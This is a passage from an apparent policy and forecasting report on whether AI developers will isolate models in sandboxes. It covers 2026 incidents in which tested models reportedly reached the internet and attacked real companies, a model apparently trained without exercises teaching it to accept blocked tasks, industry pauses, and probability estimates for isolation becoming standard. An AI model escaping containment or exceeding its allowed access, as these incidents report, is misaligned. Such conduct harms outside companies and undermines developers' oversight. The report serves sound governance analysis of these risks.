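The development of Mythos 5 is one example of this pressure, although the safeguard involved was training rather than a sandbox. Anthropic trained two versions of the model, one with early exercises that taught it to accept failure when a task was blocked and one without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it partly because it expected customers to agree. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. At the time, it had little evidence that the exercises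 worked and some sign that they made the model lazy, so it wasn't simply choosing profit over safety. But the benefit to users was easier to see than the danger to outsiders.

Shared suppliers create another gap. Models from at least three developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, reached the internet through Irregular's tests. If one of them had paid for a thorough inspection of Irregular's machines, its competitors would have benefited for free. Each could also reasonably have assumed that Irregular or another customer had already done one.

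Cost and competition do not explain every missing safeguard, however. Checking whether a machine can reach the internet takes little effort, and no developer would have lost its lead by doing it. Anthropic and Irregular failed to check because of a misunderstanding about who had set up what. Inattention explains the absence of the simplest safeguards better than a deliberate decision to save money or effort, though people tend to be less attentive to risks that fall on someone else.

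### The pauses of summer 2026

Competition does not always keep leading developers from stopping work voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training for weeks, although no law required it and both gave up research time that they could have used to get ahead. Forlini describes OpenAI's pause as the first time the company had stopped any part of AI development over safety concerns.

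The pauses were limited, though, and OpenAI kept working on its products and other research. Both companies also stopped some training in the same summer, so each lost less ground to its closest rival than it would have by stopping alone. There is no sign that they arranged this. Nolan thinks they are competing to look the most attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers leave.

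The motives were also mixed. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also found that its upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and Forlini reports that OpenAI's safety policy committed it to pause development at that point. If so, an earlier promise helped bring about a decision that might otherwise have depended on fear of bad publicity. Other observers credited the pauses to the open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build a way to slow development. A commentator known as Roon, whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, called the pauses a possible success for the letter, but suggested that next time companies should act before any loss of control.

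Anthropic's security drive in April is the best counterexample to the idea that companies act only after a public failure, since it began months before any of the break-ins came to light. Most of the work protected Anthropic itself by guarding its model weights, customer data and internal systems. Anthropic admits that the work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". A company that responds mainly to its own risks would leave this gap. An honest oversight could also explain it, but the pattern fits the theory better than the pauses alone would suggest.

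Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for tools to coordinate pacing across companies and countries. A shared rule would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of isolating models, if each company could check that the others were following it. The summer's pauses showed that two leading developers will accept a delay of weeks when their models have just attacked real companies and the public is watching. They are much weaker evidence of what those developers would do after a year without such attacks, or what a developer that has never disclosed an incident would do.

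## How likely is isolation to become standard practice, and by when?

Most leading developers will probably say publicly by the end of 2027 that they isolate high-risk tests. By then, most are unlikely to have both default isolation of their models in all four settings and published confirmation of it from an outsider, and isolation is very unlikely to be a condition of operating. Outside confirmation at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by the end of 2030 is realistic but still less likely than not.

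### Three questions with a date and a source

A forecast can be scored only if its wording specifies in advance what would count. The weak, middle and strong definitions of standard practice therefore each need a list of companies, a deadline and a source for deciding the outcome. This section uses the nine companies in the AI Safety Index (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) and two deadlines, December 31, 2027 and December 31, 2030.

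- **Weak:** Have at least five of the nine said in a public document that they normally run high-risk tests in a sandbox with restricted network access? The companies' own documents settle this.
- **Middle:** Do at least five of the nine isolate their models by default in evaluation, training, internal use and products, and has an outside party tested those boundaries? Published reports from auditors or government testers settle this.
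- **Strong:** Does a law, licence or binding standard forbid at least five of the nine to train, test or release a frontier model without isolation, and are departures rare and reported? The legal text and the regulator's records settle this.

The weak and middle questions also have an easier version that counts only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and needs two of them.

Some details of these questions could change the answer. The weak question mentions network access because AISI's July test had strong virtual machines but an open internet connection. For the middle question, an auditor should have tried to open an outside connection from inside the sandbox, since a review of written policy would have found no problem at Anthropic in July. A company's products should pass only if its main coding agent starts in a sandbox, including on users' own machines. OpenAI passes that test now and Anthropic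 does not. "Rare" in the strong question needs a number, such as one serious departure per company per year, which is arbitrary but prevents a later argument about what counts as rare.

A fixed list of companies can go out of date. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of proposed forecasting questions, instead counts any lab that has done a training run in the past two years within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time. That definition includes newcomers, but developers often keep the size of their training runs secret, so forecasters could disagree about which labs qualify. It seems simpler to keep the nine named companies, drop any that stop training frontier models, and require a majority of the rest.

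The same collection suggests a "resolution council", a panel that uses its judgement to resolve a question when public facts are insufficient. A panel with confidential access could help with the middle question, though the answer would then depend partly on who its members were.

### No public forecast on sandboxing itself

As of early December 2026, no public forecast appears to give a probability that developers will sandbox their models. *Long list of AI questions* includes suitable questions but no forecasts for them. One is what proportion of leading labs will have a policy of "boxing" models they consider sufficiently dangerous by 2025, 2030 and 2035. Another is whether the US, China, the EU, Japan or South Korea will legally require boxing for models above a certain size by those years.

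The collection took many of its governance questions from *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of 51 experts on what AI labs should do. Expert agreement is a poor guide to timing. On a scale where 2 meant strong agreement, respondents rated third-party model audits 1.80 on average. More than two years later, Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three of 30 prominent agents.

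One expert, Willison (2026), predicted in January in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* that "We’re finally going to solve sandboxing" within a year, but he gave no probability. He meant software that lets people run other people's code on their own devices without risk. He thought the technology already existed and the remaining work was to make it convenient. The tools have improved since then, but Claude Code and Gemini CLI still start with their sandboxes off, so his prediction looks too optimistic about that remaining work.

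Willison also predicted a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents, such as a worm that spreads through prompt injection and infects software packages. He admitted that he makes a prediction like this every six months and it hasn't come true yet. It is debatable whether the summer's break-ins count, because although they were serious, they happened during tests, and he was worried about people's own computers.

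### The nearest forecasts

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probability estimates, has hosted several related questions. The figures below are from 2025, before the incidents of 2026, and would probably be different now.

Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) was about whether the labs would jointly commit, before 2026, to constraining their AI's capabilities. In mid-2025, 58 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at 10%. By late October, 96 forecasters put it at 2.8%. As far as is known, the labs issued no such statement by the deadline. In May 2024, while the question was open, 16 companies jointly promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety policies, but forecasters evidently did not think that this constrained capabilities. The White House accord came nine months after the deadline, and its promises are also more about controls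 than limits on capability.

*Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (sandman, 2025) is a Metaculus question about outside tests for dangerous capabilities. In October 2025, 49 forecasters gave a 60% chance that at least one frontier model would be released in 2029 without such a test. Because a single careless company is enough for a Yes, this forecast is compatible with outside testing being normal almost everywhere. If nine developers each had a 90% chance of getting every model tested, independently of one another, the chance that all nine did so would be 0.9^9, or about 39%.

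Two other forecasts on the same page are relevant to the strong definition. Forecasters gave a 25% chance that the US would require safety checks for AI models by federal law, regulation or executive order before January 20, 2029, and a 10% chance that the government would have a formal veto over the deployment of frontier models before 2028. Either policy could be adopted without any rule on isolation.

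### Did anyone "pause" in 2026?

A betting market on AI research pauses shows how much a question's wording matters. Kalshi is an American exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 13 cents implies a chance of roughly 13%. In June 2026, Solflare's listing of a Kalshi market, *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, showed 13% for a pause before 2027.

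The threshold for a payout was very low. The terms in Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* require only that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind has paused work on "any model", or "any other AI research", for safety reasons, and they set no minimum length for the pause. OpenAI's two-week halt to reinforcement learning that summer plainly fits, because both reasons Forlini reports for it, the Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability, concern safety. On a very broad reading, even Anthropic's April freeze on changes to its training environments might have counted, two months before traders put the chance at 13%.

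It is unclear whether Kalshi has paid out or how the price moved after the pauses. The terms list both the companies and The New York Times as sources, but the shorter rules on Solflare list only the newspaper, which could lead to a dispute.

Forecasters had given much lower odds on a stricter wording. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) covered all training runs above a certain size and had a deadline at the end of 2025. In mid-2025, 85 forecasters put the chance at 2.5%. A pause of any length counted in Manifold's play-money version, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*. OpenAI's pause came after the deadline. In August the company was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning runs while smaller training continued. That resembles a pause on runs above a certain size, but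 OpenAI did not announce one covering all training.

By October, traders considered a pause much more likely. On October 10, traders on Polymarket, another prediction market, gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). The article presents this as the chance that Anthropic halts all model training, but it does not quote the market's rules. Anthropic had already paused some training environments over the summer. If another partial pause would have counted, 40% is unremarkable, but it seems far too high for a complete halt within three weeks.

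| Wording | Odds | Would OpenAI's summer pause meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Any of four companies pauses work on any model, or any AI research, for safety reasons | 13% (June 2026) | Yes, on a plain reading |
| Any of three companies announces a pause of all training runs above a certain size | 2.5% (mid-2025) | Arguable, apart from the missed deadline |
| A company stops all frontier training for three months (invented for comparison) | None | No |

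"Isolates its models" is as vague as "pauses". Depending on the wording, it could mean running one test in a container or sandboxing everything the company runs. A market on isolation would also have trouble gathering information if it had rules like those of the Kalshi market, which bars employees of its source organisations, including the four AI companies, and anyone else with material inside information. Such rules would exclude most of the people who know whether a sandbox is really closed.

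### How long similar changes took

The adoption of frontier safety policies is the closest precedent for the weak definition. The first company published one in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR. By then twenty companies had made the Seoul promise to publish one, so at most 60% had kept it. METR lists five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), so a bare majority had policies within about two years of the first one. None of the three Chinese companies in the index did.

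The policies had also become less uniform as they spread. Only eight of the twelve included conditions for halting development, and only four of those eight came from the nine companies in the index. Most of the nine had therefore published a policy, but fewer than half had published one with this safeguard. Isolation could easily follow the same pattern, with many companies mentioning a sandbox and fewer saying that it is offline. Companies would also have to make the sandbox work, which takes more than publishing a document. On the other hand, developers now have public break-ins to answer for, which they did not when they wrote those policies.

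Browser sandboxing is a better comparison for products. Google's Chrome launched in 2008 with a sandbox around the code that displays web pages. Apple's Safari followed in 2011 and Firefox only around 2017, so the practice took about nine years to reach all the main browsers. As with coding agents, a few vendors set the defaults and most users never changed them. But web pages work without access to the files on a user's laptop, so the sandbox caused users almost no inconvenience, whereas a coding agent needs some of those files. Agent vendors can start with mature tools such as Seatbelt, though, which should make the change faster than it was for browsers.

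Web encryption is an example of how a practice spreads when outsiders can see who has adopted it. Netscape introduced encryption for websites in the mid-1990s, but for two decades most sites used it only for payments and logins, if at all. Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance in 2013 made encryption more urgent, and in late 2015 the nonprofit service Let's Encrypt began giving away the necessary certificates. About half of page loads were encrypted by early 2017. Chrome began labelling every unencrypted site "Not secure" in 2018, and by 2020 a large majority of page loads were encrypted.

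There have already been alarming disclosures about isolation, and free sandbox software is available. But isolation has no equivalent of the browser label that marks unencrypted websites as "not secure", because outsiders can't see whether a company's training cluster is offline. Auditors could put similar pressure on developers if they publish what they find. Adoption could then be quick, because only a handful of developers would have to change, compared with millions of websites.

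These precedents are all successes, which makes them a biased sample. Software for encrypting private email has been available since 1991, but very few people use it, mainly because it is inconvenient. Users and a developer's own engineers could resist sandboxes that interrupt their work for the same reason.

### A worked example with six companies

Suppose that six companies each have a probability of 0.8 of adopting some isolation rule by a given date. This figure, like the others in the example, is invented. If the companies decide independently, the probability that all six adopt is

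0.8^6 ≈ 0.26,

and the probability that at least five do is

0.8^6 + 6 × 0.8^5 × 0.2 ≈ 0.66.

A practice that each company is likely to adopt can therefore still be unlikely to become universal.

However, companies' decisions are correlated, because they face the same regulators, read about the same incidents and watch one another. Suppose outside pressure has a two-in-three chance of being strong, in which case each company adopts with probability 0.95. Otherwise the pressure is weak and each adopts with probability 0.5. Each company's overall probability is still 0.8, but the probabilities for the group change.

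| Result | Independent decisions | Shared pressure |
|---|---|---|
| All six adopt | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| At least five adopt | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| At least four adopt | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Three or fewer adopt | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Shared pressure nearly doubles the chance that all the companies adopt isolation. It also more than doubles the chance that half or more do not, because weak pressure affects them all at once. A forecaster who ignores shared pressure will therefore underestimate the chance that all companies adopt isolation and overestimate the chance that most do, which is the threshold in the weak and middle definitions.

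The middle definition also requires each company to meet several conditions. Suppose a company has a 0.9 probability of isolating its tests by default, 0.9 for training, 0.6 for internal use and 0.8 for products, and a 0.5 probability of getting a published outside check. If these were independent, the chance of meeting all five conditions would be about 0.19. But a company that takes isolation seriously in one setting is more likely to do so in another, so the true figure would be higher than 0.19, though it cannot exceed 0.5, the probability of the least likely condition.

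### Estimates for 2027 and 2030

The ranges below are this reference's own judgement as of December 2026. They do not come from a market, a survey or a statistical model.

| Question | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Already met | Already met |
| Weak, five of nine companies | 75–90% | 90–97% |
| Middle, two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 3–8% | 20–40% |
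| Middle, five of nine companies | 1–3% | 8–20% |
| Strong, five of nine companies | Under 2% | 4–12% |

For the weak question to resolve yes, three more companies must say that they run tests in isolation. Google, Meta and xAI have all signed the White House accord, which calls for minimum standards by January 31, 2027, and all three had published safety policies by the end of 2025. Writing a sentence about isolated tests would take them little effort, and some may already have done so. If xAI did not, Mistral or one of the Chinese companies could count instead. The probability is not higher mainly because a company can describe its tests as "secure" or "controlled" without mentioning network access.

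For the middle question, 2027 is very soon. The accord's signatories are only now hiring auditors, who might not test sandboxes and don't have to publish their reports. Anthropic would also have to turn on Claude Code's sandbox by default, and most companies would have to limit their internal agents much more tightly.

There is perhaps a 50% chance that at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will have published outside checks covering all four settings by 2030. If they have, there is perhaps a 65% chance that the checks will show isolation by default in all four, so the chance of both is about 33%. The nine-company version is harder to meet because it would probably also need xAI or a Chinese developer, and none of these has shown much sign of inviting outside checks.

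Actual practice will probably be better than the middle rows suggest, because a company can isolate its models without publishing proof. There is perhaps a 45–65% chance that, by the end of 2030, two of the three leaders will isolate by default in all four settings, whether or not anyone has checked. Internal use is the main source of doubt, because internal agents need broad access.

The strong estimate starts from the 25% chance that forecasters gave in 2025 to mandatory federal safety checks by January 2029. The incidents and the later deadline justify a higher figure, perhaps 50%, for some binding technical safety regime that covers most of the nine by the end of 2030. Congress could impose it, or the EU, whose AI Act already applies to foreign companies that sell there. There might be a 30% chance that such a regime expressly requires isolation, since legislators often prefer to regulate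 results, as the present AI laws mostly do. If it does, there might be a 50% chance that departures are both reported and rare. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 7.5%.

All the 2030 figures also depend on how capable the models become. If models become much better at hacking, isolation would matter more, but auditors would find it harder to say honestly that a boundary works. Developers might then rely more on monitoring and training, and treat the sandbox as a secondary protection.

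### What would change the estimates

The new values below are also rough judgements, and each assumes that nothing else has changed.

| Observation | Estimate it would change | New value |
|---|---|---|
| The January 2027 standards name isolation for high-risk tests | Weak, nine companies, 2027 | Above 95% |
| The standards are unpublished or do not mention isolation | Weak, nine companies, 2027 | About 70% |
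| An auditor publishes a test of a leading developer's sandboxes by the end of 2027 | Middle, three leaders, 2030 | About 45% |
| Auditors' reports are still confidential at the end of 2028 | Middle, three leaders, 2030 | Below 15% |
| Claude Code starts with its sandbox on | Middle, three leaders, 2030 | A few points higher |
| A new agent without a sandbox becomes very popular, and rivals loosen their defaults | Middle, both versions, 2030 | About a third lower |
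| Congress passes a licensing law that requires isolation | Strong, 2030 | Above 40% |

The effect of another incident would depend on where it happened. A further break-in during a hacking test would mostly reinforce changes that developers are already making. An internal agent that damaged its developer's own systems would probably do more to make isolation standard under the middle definition, because internal use is where isolation is weakest and the developer would suffer the damage. An attack through a popular coding agent could change product defaults within weeks. If the sandbox involved had just passed an audit, the incident would also weaken the case for relying on auditors.

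A long period without incidents would lower the estimates for the middle and strong definitions. Willison cites what the security researcher Johann Rehberger calls the normalisation of deviance in AI, in which people get used to working unsafely because nothing bad has happened to them yet. Willison includes himself, since he runs coding agents with almost unlimited access and feels reassured each time they do his computer no harm. Developers could become lax in the same way if the restrictions of 2026 came to seem too burdensome for a problem they considered outdated. An early sign would be developers restoring live web access in frontier training without explaining what had made it safe.
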